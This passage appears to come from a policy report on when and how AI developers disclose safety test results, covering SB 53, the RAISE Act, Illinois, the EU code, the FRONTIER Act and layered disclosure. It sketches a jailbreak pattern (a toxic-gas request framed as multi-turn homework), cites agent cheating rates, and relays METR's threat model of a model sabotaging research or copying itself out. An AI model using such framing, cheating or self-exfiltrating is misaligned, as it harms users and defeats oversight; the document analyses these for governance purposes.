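Raters reply that they publish their tests' limitations and the detailed results behind the headline grade, and that they keep improving the tests. McGregor and colleagues provide some support for this in AILuminate's case. They identified 57 ways a benchmark can mislead the people who rely on it, then scored 26 benchmarks out of 100 on how well they guard against them. AILuminate came first with an average of 74, ahead of the next best at 61, and was the only one to earn credit for studying how potential users understand its presentation. Its weakest area was coverage, at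 51. Some of the scorers also worked on AILuminate, and the scores depend on the scorers' own estimates of how serious each problem is.

Gray Swan answers the charge by publishing the results behind its comparisons, so that others can challenge and reuse them. iAfrica reports that its co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the cheating rate to aim for is "very close to 0%", because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. Even the second-best developer's rate of 4.1% is well above that target.

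Grades also have a practical use, because schools and businesses will choose AI products with or without them, and many would otherwise go by price and reputation. A grade based on a fair test can show them that one system gives dangerous answers more often than another. It is much weaker evidence that either is safe enough for eleven-year-olds. Raters could make this distinction clearer by printing the numbers next to the word, in a line such as "Good: 1.5% of answers unsafe, against 2% for the reference system." A school could then see that "Good" still means 15 unsafe answers to every 1,000 test prompts.

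## When the report must appear, and when it has

A school that signs a contract in June gets no help from a test result published in August. Most legislators who have considered the question have set the deadline at the day of release. California has had such a rule since 1 January 2026, and the rules in New York and Illinois take effect in 2027. All three laws cover only the largest models and require much less information than a deployer would want.

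### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier developers". These are people or companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. To give a sense of scale, 25,000 chips that each sustained 400 trillion operations a second would take about 116 days to get there:

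10^26 / (25,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 10^7 seconds

A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with extra duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) estimates that only a few companies meet both thresholds now, but that the number could rise quickly by 2030. A start-up that had raised billions and trained a model as capable as its rivals' would have only the lighter duties if it had sold little the year before.

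The company selling the reading tutor has no duties, because it did not train the model. On a plain reading, it would still have none if it fine-tuned an open-weight model, unless it used 10^26 operations of its own.

Every frontier developer must publish a "transparency report" on its website with seven items, none of which requires safety testing. They are the website's address, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

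Large developers must add summaries of four more things:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- other steps they took under their "frontier AI framework", a public document in which they explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks

A system card that contains all this is enough. The developer may redact some details, such as trade secrets, if it explains why.

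SB 53 requires only "summaries", without the number of trials, the settings or the failure rates, so a developer could summarize an assessment of several hundred pages in a few paragraphs. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, covering only a single incident in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping human control.

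A tutor that gave one child dangerous advice would fall far outside that definition. The tutoring company could therefore find nothing about self-harm, planted instructions or invented facts in a report that met every requirement. Developers often publish test results on these topics, but SB 53 does not require them to.

SB 53 also sets no pass mark. The closest equivalent is that large developers must follow their own frameworks, which must explain how they define dangerous levels of capability. Each developer chooses those levels and may change them. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. It could apparently relax a limit, release a model under it, and disclose the change almost a month later. The report on the model would be on time, but readers might compare its results with the old limit.

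### Release day

The report is due "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. SB 53 uses "deploy" for what this account calls release. A developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. Giving fifty paying customers access counts as deployment, even if the developer calls it a preview, but use by the developer's own employees does not.

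SB 53 makes an exception for giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. This is sensible, since outside testers need the model before anyone can report their results. But a developer could describe a two-month trial by 200 businesses as an evaluation, and the law contains no test for deciding whether that was the trial's main purpose.

A developer can comply by posting the report when the model goes on sale, which leaves deployers no time to read it first. How much this matters depends on who controls the switch to the new model. Suppose the tutoring company needs ten working days to read the report and repeat the important tests with its own instructions. If it can keep using the old model in the meantime, same-day publication delays any improvements from the new model by two weeks. If its product automatically uses the developer's latest model, eleven-year-olds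 will be talking to the new one before anyone at the company has read the report. People who use the developer's own app are usually switched automatically too.

An earlier deadline would have drawbacks. Publishing two weeks before release would alert rivals to the new model. The developer would also have to stop changing the model by then, or the report would describe a slightly different version from the one released. And the deadline could delay a model that is safer than the one it replaces.

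Staged release avoids much of this problem. A limited preview already counts as deployment, so the report has to appear when the preview starts, and everyone outside the preview can read it while they wait for access. SB 53 also allows a developer to release a model to everyone on the first day, which leaves no one time to read the report first.

SB 53 doesn't define a substantial modification, so each developer decides when a change is big enough to need a new report. A large developer must describe in its framework how it makes that decision, but smaller frontier developers don't need a framework and so don't have to explain theirs. This is a weak point for schools, where vendors may already change the AI in a product without telling anyone. A developer could make a series of small updates, none of them substantial by its own definition, and end up with a model that behaves quite differently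 from the one in the report.

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to publish a compliant report can be fined at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the largest fine for a missing report is less than one day's revenue. A large developer may well worry more about the embarrassment of breaking the law than about the fine. Smaller frontier developers must publish too, but the penalty clause does not cover them, so they face no fine under SB 53 if they don't.

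### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that the amendment brought the act close to SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a report due before or at the time of deployment and an exemption for companies that only build on other people's models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats much of California's wording.

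| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| Report due | Before or with deployment | Before or with deployment | Before or with deployment |
| Large developers also publish | Risk summaries and a framework | Much the same as California | The same, with summaries in machine-readable form, plus a yearly outside audit |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
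| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois's duty to publish a transparency report has no start date of its own, so it appears to begin when the act takes effect in January 2027. The report's risk summaries must cover assessments made under the developer's framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. During 2027 a large developer could therefore argue that it has nothing to summarise for Illinois. This should matter little in practice, since the same company will already have a framework for California.

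From January 2027, Illinois will also forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, but includes no test results.

People in any state can read a report on a website, so the second and third laws will add few new readers. But they add two more attorneys general who can sue, and they make it harder for a developer to avoid the duty by staying out of one state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice.

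In the European Union, most of the information goes to a regulator instead. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lets developers voluntarily show that they meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses this risk. A developer that signs the code must send a detailed report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more working days if it supplies an interim report straight away.

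The public gets less than the regulator, because signatories publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can skip the summary for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed. Californians therefore have a firmer right to see something on release day, but the European regulator sees far more than any American state does.

The European penalties are also much larger. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the limit is €300 million. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The threat of a large fine is therefore too recent to explain anything developers did in 2025.

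### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would apply a similar rule across the United States. It uses the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53 and the same deadline, before or at deployment, but differs in several ways that matter for publication.

Every frontier developer has to publish a report covering each assessment of catastrophic risk under its framework, along with the results. Smaller developers still don't need a framework, so some would have no such assessments to report. The bill also uses a better test of size, counting a developer as large if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. That would include rich start-ups with few sales, which face lighter rules under SB 53.

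Late publication would cost more because each day counts as a separate violation, though the limit is again $1 million per violation. A report six weeks late could cost a developer $42 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court treated the delay as one violation. The attorney general could also seek a court order to make the developer comply. These penalties would apply to every frontier developer, including smaller ones.

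The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change to a model's deployment that calls for a new risk assessment, such as a new feature or the release of the model's weights (the trained parameters). A federal official would have 180 days to set out criteria. This is clearer than letting each company decide, but the definition seems to fit changes in access better than changes in behaviour. If a developer retrained a model so that it refused fewer dangerous requests, and offered it through the same service with the same features, it could argue that the deployment had not changed.

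The deadline also has an exception. A developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations, for security or national security reasons, may send its report to the government and delay publication until it deploys the model without those obligations. This would suit a company that wanted to let a few security firms find and fix software flaws before attackers had access to the same model. But the first outside users could then be using the model for months before the public saw a report.

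The dispute over the bill has mainly been about state laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the original version would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect minors, regulate deployers and set conditions for what they buy. A state could therefore require safety results from the company selling the reading tutor, or refuse to buy it without them.

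On 19 November Trahan released a new outline under which state laws more protective than the bill would survive. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was not yet public. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. The original bill is stricter than California's law because it has daily penalties, but more lenient because it allows a deferral for confidential deployments. Which one counts as more protective could depend on whether a court compared them as a whole or clause by clause.

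Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats take control of the House in January, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. The state laws will therefore probably be the only American publication rules in force for some time.

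### Launches without a report

Before SB 53 took effect, publication depended on promises, and three major launches in 2025 show how developers interpreted them.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested it for safety, and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. Within days anyone with a Google account could use the model. Google published a short report in mid-April, about three weeks after launch, and a fuller one at the end of the month.

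OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 and did not plan to publish a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model". A month later, the company argued that GPT-4.1 added no new ways of interacting with the model and was no more intelligent than its existing o3, so it did not raise the same safety questions. By then OpenAI had put some test results for GPT-4.1 online.

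xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and described it as the most intelligent model in the world. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company in public for publishing no safety results. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The company's model card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

OpenAI's explanation has some merit. If a new model can do only what an earlier one could, most of what a safety report says about its capabilities may already be public. But a deployer still needs to know how the new model behaves, because it can behave worse than the earlier one even if it is no more capable. Google's explanation is weaker, because calling a model experimental does not make it less dangerous when millions of people can use it.

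SB 53 would change these arguments but not settle all of them. Google could not rely on calling a model "experimental", because what matters is whether third parties can use it. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's abilities with those of o3, but the legal question would be how much computing power went into training GPT-4.1, which outsiders cannot easily check if the company keeps the total private. xAI would have missed the deadline if Grok 4 passed the 10^26 threshold, which seems likely given the company's account of how heavily it scaled up training.

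People remember these three launches because the reports were missing, so they show that voluntary promises can fail but not how often. SemiAnalysis tried to measure the frequency by counting Chinese releases, according to China Economic Review. Of the 31 results it could match to a release, 22 came after the launch, so only 1.1% of all releases had a result on time. These companies published results late more often than on time, but far more often they published none.

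The 3.6% figure probably overstates the problem for the models that matter most. Nine developers made 857 releases in under six years, or about 17 a year each, so the total must include many minor variants that no law would require a report for. A variant with no result of its own may also be very similar to a model that has one. Counting only each company's main models, or weighting releases by how many people use them, would be more useful to a buyer.

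The figure also does not show that Chinese developers are worse than American ones. That would require applying the same definitions to every American release, including small models and minor updates, which SemiAnalysis did not do. American companies publish long reports on their best-known models, but they would also look worse in a count that gave every release equal weight.

### Danger before release

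Testing a car before sale is soon enough because it can't hit anyone until it leaves the factory. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) gives crash tests, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices as examples of checks on products whose main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model, however, can harm people who are not customers while it is still inside the company that made it.

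METR gives three ways this could happen. Someone could steal the model and use it without its safeguards. Employees could misuse it, for ideological or practical reasons. Or the model, working as an agent within the company, could pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. The last could occur even during training, and a report published on release day would come too late for all three.

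The danger from theft is also harder to remove. A developer can take a model off the market to stop customers from misusing it, and can stop its own staff from using it. But someone could still steal the weights as long as the company keeps a copy.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 January, lets its staff use it from 15 January and sells access from 1 May. The model could be stolen from 1 January, and staff could misuse it from 15 January, but SB 53 doesn't require the public report until 1 May. The law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. If the developer sent its previous summary at the end of December, the next would be due at the end of March, after more than ten weeks of internal use. The public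 wouldn't see that summary, because SB 53 exempts it from public records requests.

METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, forecast what their next models will be able to do, and secure a model before making a more powerful one. It still considers testing before release necessary. It also wants developers to disclose dangerous capabilities even in models that are not public, partly so that people can prepare. If people knew that a company had an image generator that could fake a photograph of anything, they could be more suspicious of photographs.

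A good objection to publishing that early, part of which METR acknowledges, is that secrecy gives a model some protection, since thieves are less likely to go after something they don't know exists. Thieves who read that an unreleased model is exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems would know exactly what to steal. METR answers that responsible disclosure need not be immediate, just as a researcher who finds a software flaw gives the maker time to fix it before announcing it.

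Different information therefore needs different deadlines. Developers can publish their rules for internal use at any time, since the rules reveal little about a particular model. Results about an unreleased model could go first to a government office that can keep them secure, ideally before staff start using the model, and then to the public at release. SB 53 roughly follows this pattern, but its confidential summaries can arrive months after internal use starts. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revised bill would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. This is one of the internal uses for which waiting until a public launch makes the least sense.

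By the same argument, the deadline cannot depend only on what buyers need. The tutoring company loses nothing if it learns about a model's weapons-related abilities on the day of release, because it could not have bought the model sooner. The people a stolen model might harm are not buying it, and they depend on someone else acting on the information before release.

### Open-weight models

A release-day deadline for the report is hardest to defend when the model is open-weight. If a reader finds an alarming result an hour after launch, the developer can still restrict an online service, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

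The laws mostly treat both kinds of release alike. SB 53's definition of deployment covers letting others copy or modify a model, so a new open-weight frontier model needs a report on its first day. The rule is less clear when a developer sells access to a model for three months and then publishes the weights. The model is no longer new and its parameters have not changed, so the developer needs another report only if its own framework treats the release of weights as a substantial modification. The FRONTIER Act settles this by naming the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification.

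Three months of online service before the weights come out could itself be useful, because outsiders would have time to find problems while the developer could still withdraw the model. Suppose there is a 2% chance each day that someone discovers a serious flaw. The chance of finding it within *n* days is

1 − 0.98^*n*

which is 45% after 30 days and 84% after 90. The 2% is invented, and the chance would be lower for flaws that appear only once someone removes the safeguards. Still, even a month's delay could catch problems that no report published on the same day as the weights would prevent.

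A drawback of delay is that researchers, small companies and people in countries that the commercial services don't reach would wait longer for a model they could run themselves. A university group might not have the money to run an online service first. A reasonable compromise would be to require the wait only when tests without safeguards find a dangerous capability, though somebody would have to decide what counts as dangerous.

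SB 53 is weakest on changes made to a model after its release. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and publish the result, and removing its safeguards can take an afternoon and far fewer than 10^26 operations. The altered model may be much more dangerous than the original, but SB 53 does not require a report on it.

### Keeping the report current

A report can be accurate on release day and misleading a month later. Suppose it gives a 2% failure rate in March, and in April somebody publishes a jailbreak that raises the rate to 30%. The model has not changed, so SB 53 does not require a new report, and a company that chooses the model in May will still see the 2% figure. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

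SB 53 requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The reports are confidential, and from January 2027 the state will publish only anonymised, combined information about them once a year. A deployer might never learn that an incident involved the model it uses. Illinois requires developers to submit incident reports within 72 hours, but it also keeps individual reports confidential.

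Europe's code of practice comes closer to a proper duty to update. Signatories must revise a model's report when they have reason to believe their case for its safety no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models. But the revised report goes to the AI Office, and the public has no general right to see it.

Some developers do update their published results voluntarily. In May 2025 OpenAI opened a "safety evaluations hub", a web page with results for several of its models on harmful requests, jailbreaks, false statements and conflicts between instructions. OpenAI said that system cards describe a model at launch, whereas it would update the hub periodically. The hub gave GPT-4.1 a public set of results it had lacked at release and let readers compare models on the same tests. It covered only part of OpenAI's testing, and OpenAI chose which tests to include and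 when to update the results.

Updating a results page can erase the record of earlier results. A school that bought a product because of its 2% failure rate would want to show that the figure was 2% on the day it signed. Developers could keep every earlier result on the page, with its date, the model version and the reason for the change. When they replace a test with a harder one, they could run both once on the same model, so that readers don't mistake a worse score on the harder test for a drop in safety.

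Updates also have to reach the people who need them. American car buyers see crash ratings without searching because the ratings must appear on the price sticker. An AI developer can reach its deployers even more easily, because it already sends them bills and technical notices. If the jailbreak failure rate rose from 2% to 30%, a short message saying so would help the tutoring company more than a corrected figure on a page it last read in March.

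## What the public sees, what deployers get and what is withheld

A parent wants to know whether the reading tutor is dangerous, the company selling it has to choose its settings, and a government investigator may need to repeat the safety test. A single public document serves them badly, because the exact test wording the investigator needs would also help an attacker.

One solution is to disclose test results in layers. The public gets a summary, deployers get what they need to configure and monitor their products, and regulators or vetted researchers get the full record.

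### One weakness in three versions

Suppose a developer tests whether its model will help users make a toxic gas from household products. The model gives prohibited help in 2 of 400 direct requests (0.5%), but in 72 of 400 conversations (18%) where the user presents the request as chemistry homework and spreads it over several messages. An optional filter reduces this to 8 of the 400 homework conversations (2%), but also blocks 3% of ordinary chemistry questions.

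| | Public | Deployers | Regulators and vetted researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakness | The model version, the kind of request, and failure rates of 0.5% at best, 18% at worst and 2% with the filter | Also the general pattern: long conversations framed as schoolwork | All 1,200 conversations, with the wording that worked |
| The remedy | That a filter exists, and when the developer expects a permanent fix | How to switch the filter on, and what it blocks by mistake | The filter's design, results with no safeguards at all, and fixes that failed |
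| After release | Where to report a failure | The warning to look for in the logs, and harmless prompts that show whether the filter works | Incident records, and the reasons for releasing the model anyway |

The tutoring company can act on its version. If one in 2,000 of its 10,000 daily conversations contains such a request, it gets five a day. At the 18% rate, the tutor would give a child dangerous help nearly once a day. With the filter, it would do so about once every ten days. A reading tutor gets few chemistry questions, so the filter would interfere little with its lessons. A company selling chemistry lessons might prefer to have staff review long conversations instead.

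The deployers' version is unlikely to stay secret. If 500 deployers receive it and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. For 20 vetted researchers with the same individual risk, the chance is 18%. The developer should assume that attackers will read anything it sends deployers, and leave out the attack prompts that worked.

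Disclosing results in layers also lets a developer hide bad news. It could tell the public that the model is "robust on chemical safety" and show the 18% only to a regulator. A summary can safely omit methods, but it has left out too much if someone who read the full record would reach a different verdict on the model.

### Reasons for keeping results back

Publishing the prompts that beat a safeguard before a fix is ready shows attackers how to beat it. Even a hint about the method, such as the one about homework, narrows their search, but a failure rate alone gives them very little. The method may not stay secret for long, since *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people already post many jailbreaks on social media. This is a reason to withhold the prompts only until there is a fix, rather than permanently. A delay makes less sense for an open-weight model, because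 whoever runs a downloaded copy needs the warning to protect their own users.

Developers also have trade secrets, such as the mixture of training data or the design of a filter. They have a weak case for treating a failure rate as one, because a rival with an account could measure it by running similar tests on the released model. Results from a version without safeguards are harder for outsiders to reproduce, but they still reveal little about how to build the model. Developers have a stronger case for keeping training data secret, but they can name the general sources without publishing the exact mixture.

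Governments may have good reason to hide some tests. If a threshold for dangerous hacking ability were published, a hostile state could learn what American officials fear, and perhaps what the US government's own hackers can do. That justifies classifying the threshold, but not who applies it or how a developer can appeal. In August 2026 a group of senators wrote to the administration about its limits on access to advanced models. They in effect asked for layered disclosure, requesting an unclassified answer within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

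The last reason for withholding material is to keep test questions out of training data, as with AILuminate's hidden prompts. That justifies hiding the questions but not the results, since a developer can publish a score, the number of questions and a few retired examples without revealing the questions still in use.

### California's rule on redactions

Under California's SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. These grounds do not include keeping test questions usable for future tests, so a developer would have to justify withholding the questions on one of the listed grounds, most plausibly as a trade secret.

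The published version must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years. A useful notice about the invented weakness might read:

> We have removed two pages of test conversations. They contain wording that got past our safeguards, and publishing them would help people make a toxic gas. The failure rates above include these conversations.

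A developer might instead write "Removed for public safety" and argue that it had met the duty, because SB 53 does not specify how detailed the description must be. Readers could not tell whether the missing pages held dangerous prompts or an embarrassing result.

The developer initially decides which redactions are necessary, and the redaction rule does not require it to file the complete version with the state. The five-year retention duty at least preserves the evidence in case the attorney general later challenges a redaction in court.

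A larger gap exists because large developers need to publish only summaries of their risk assessments. They must explain why they redact a passage, but not why they leave a finding out of the summary. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk limits what a summary can omit, but the homework weakness would probably not count as such a risk.

### What deployers lack

Buyers of business software often get security information that the vendor doesn't publish. An accounting firm examines the vendor's controls and writes a SOC 2 report, which the vendor typically shows to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. A shorter version, SOC 3, is for the public. OpenAI and Anthropic offer SOC 2 reports to business customers in much the same way. But these reports cover how a company protects its systems and its customers' data, so the tutoring company couldn't learn from them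 how often the model helps a child make toxic gas.

Companies that build on open-weight models depend even more on documents, because they may have no contract with the developer and nobody to ask. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, 376 had some safety-specific content and only 106 referred to an acceptable-use policy. The most popular of them were no better documented than the rest. What a card covered depended mostly on the developer. Meta's and Google's cards used more safety terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen.

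The study counted a card as covering a hazard if it contained at least one word from a list for that hazard. By that measure, 288 cards covered information security, 256 covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, and 183 covered harmful bias. These counts are probably too high. The list for weapons dangers includes any word beginning with "capabilit", and the list for information security includes "capabilities" and "availability". A card that used the word "capabilities" only to praise its model would therefore count towards both.

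More seriously, many of the cards warn that the model "may generate harmful content" without saying what the developer tested, what went wrong or under what conditions. The tutoring company can't configure anything based on such a warning.

The cards also rarely show where a model's behaviour came from. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or have another model grade its answers, and the new model can end up with some of the same behaviour. A small open-weight model trained on the outputs of the model with the homework weakness may have the same weakness, but a company using the small model would have no reason to think that a warning about the original applied to its own product.

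Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that would fill both gaps. It would list which earlier models influenced this one, how, and in what proportion. It would also report how the model responded to direct requests, reworded requests, role-play and gradual escalation over several messages, which is where the homework weakness would show up. Anyone who retrains the model would have to test it again and update the card.

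They also consider an old objection to mandatory disclosure, that people ignore nutrition labels and privacy notices. They reply that model cards are for technically capable companies, not consumers. That is plausible for a tutoring company with engineers, but less so for a teacher who downloads a model at home. The template has dozens of boxes and relies on developers to report honestly about their own models. Its designers warn against overloading readers.

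The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build on it. Models released under a free and open-source licence are generally exempt unless they pose systemic risk. A company running a smaller open-weight model may therefore get the least help, even though it has to supply its own safeguards. It can, however, test the model as much as it likes if it has the staff.

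### Grades without names in China

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has tested far more than it has disclosed. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes July 2025 results for 15 models tested as coding tools. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated the risk "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two, but it omitted the models' names from most of its published results.

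Only four of the 15 models did better than medium risk, so a buyer can work out from the totals that at least five of Alibaba's nine were at medium or high risk. The totals don't show which ones, or who made the two high-risk models. The buyer therefore can't know which two to avoid, and all three developers come under suspicion.

CAICT's November 2025 report also says that one unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced 200% more harmful content when attacked. That means the rate tripled, but a rise from 1% to 3% would matter much less to a deployer than one from 20% to 60%.

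CAICT works with an industry alliance to persuade companies to take part, and it may have to keep results anonymous because fewer companies might volunteer if a bad grade would appear beside their name. Researchers can still learn about a type of failure from the unnamed results, but the developer of the safest model gets no public credit. For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register and promised certificates and published results. A scheme like that could help buyers more if it also names the models that do badly.

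### A private rulebook in Washington

The US government has kept both the rules and the results of its review private. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It ruled out a mandatory licence.

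The order classifies the measuring process but not the framework, which many people therefore expected to read once it was ready. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August that the White House had met its deadline but would not describe the framework's contents. Speaking generally, an official said that materials being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

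According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models. During the review, developers would have to limit their own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs of who used it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Makers of open models worry that customers will move towards closed models that seem to have government approval.

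Customers don't learn much from the reviews either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither side has to release the results or even say that a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but a deployer can't tell from that whether the government found a problem.

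Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Twenty-eight organisations, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they accept that the government may need to withhold some parts. They ask for the standards, requirements and process, partly because Congress is writing its own rules and can't learn from a framework it hasn't seen.

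The Semafor commentary that compared the framework to secret car tests also defended the secrecy. It argued that the government has little to hide yet, because the science is about as mature as aviation was in the 1920s and nobody can certify a model as safe. The government instead gains early knowledge of what new models can do, which any government would want to keep private because it is valuable for both cyberattack and cyberdefence.

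The second argument is a good reason to classify what the tests find about hacking, but not to hide which models qualify or what a developer must do to pass. If the framework contains little, publishing it would do little harm and would stop customers from treating a review as proof of safety. Car testers can publish everything because a description of a crash barrier doesn't help anyone cause a crash. Publishing a working cyberattack could help someone carry one out, so the comparison with car ratings supports publishing the rules more than it supports publishing the test materials.

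The government's action against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June had already shown how withholding evidence can prolong a dispute. Researchers at Amazon had found the jailbreak, but neither Amazon nor the government published their report when the export controls took effect on 12 June. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Her view carries some weight because she had read the report, though Anthropic had selected her to see it.

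Two days after the order, security specialists led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, published *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked the government to lift the controls. The signatories understood that the research had tested whether Fable could recognize insecure code, which any model that writes secure code must be able to do. They said that GPT-5.5, other Anthropic models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatures that evening, and SC Media later reported more than 100.

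Not all the signatories wanted AI regulation, but they asked that any regulation be based on scientific evaluations with input from industry and academia, and that the rules be made democratically. They also asked that enforcement be fair and transparent, that companies get time to fix problems, and that the rules restrict no more than public safety required.

Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around Anthropic's safeguards, which security experts thought might be impossible. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it had blocked the jailbreak. A few days earlier, the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that the severity of the flaw was still disputed. A public summary comparing Fable with other models on the same tasks could have settled much of the dispute without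 revealing the jailbreak.

### Reporting flaws after release

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes the established routine for disclosing software flaws, in which the finder tells the vendor first and the public later. Researchers commonly allow about 90 days for a fix, and the prospect of publication gives the vendor a reason to hurry.

AI complicates this because the same flaw often affects several companies' models. If a chemistry teacher finds the homework weakness in one product, rival models may share it, and so may hundreds of products built on any of them. The teacher can't identify all the affected companies. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass such reports on to competitors.

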